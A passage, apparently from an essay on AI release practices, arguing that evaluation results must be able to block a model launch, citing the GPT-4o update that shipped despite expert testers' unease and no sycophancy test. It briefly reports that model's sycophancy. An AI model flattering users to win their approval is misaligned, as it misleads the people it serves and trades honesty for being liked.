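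The company also has to be able to block a release because of the results. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, users in a small trial liked the new version, and the company released it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good. A company training on wellbeing scores would do well to decide in advance which held-out results would block a release, because by the time they arrive it will have a model whose users report feeling better, and it may be reluctant to hold that model back.
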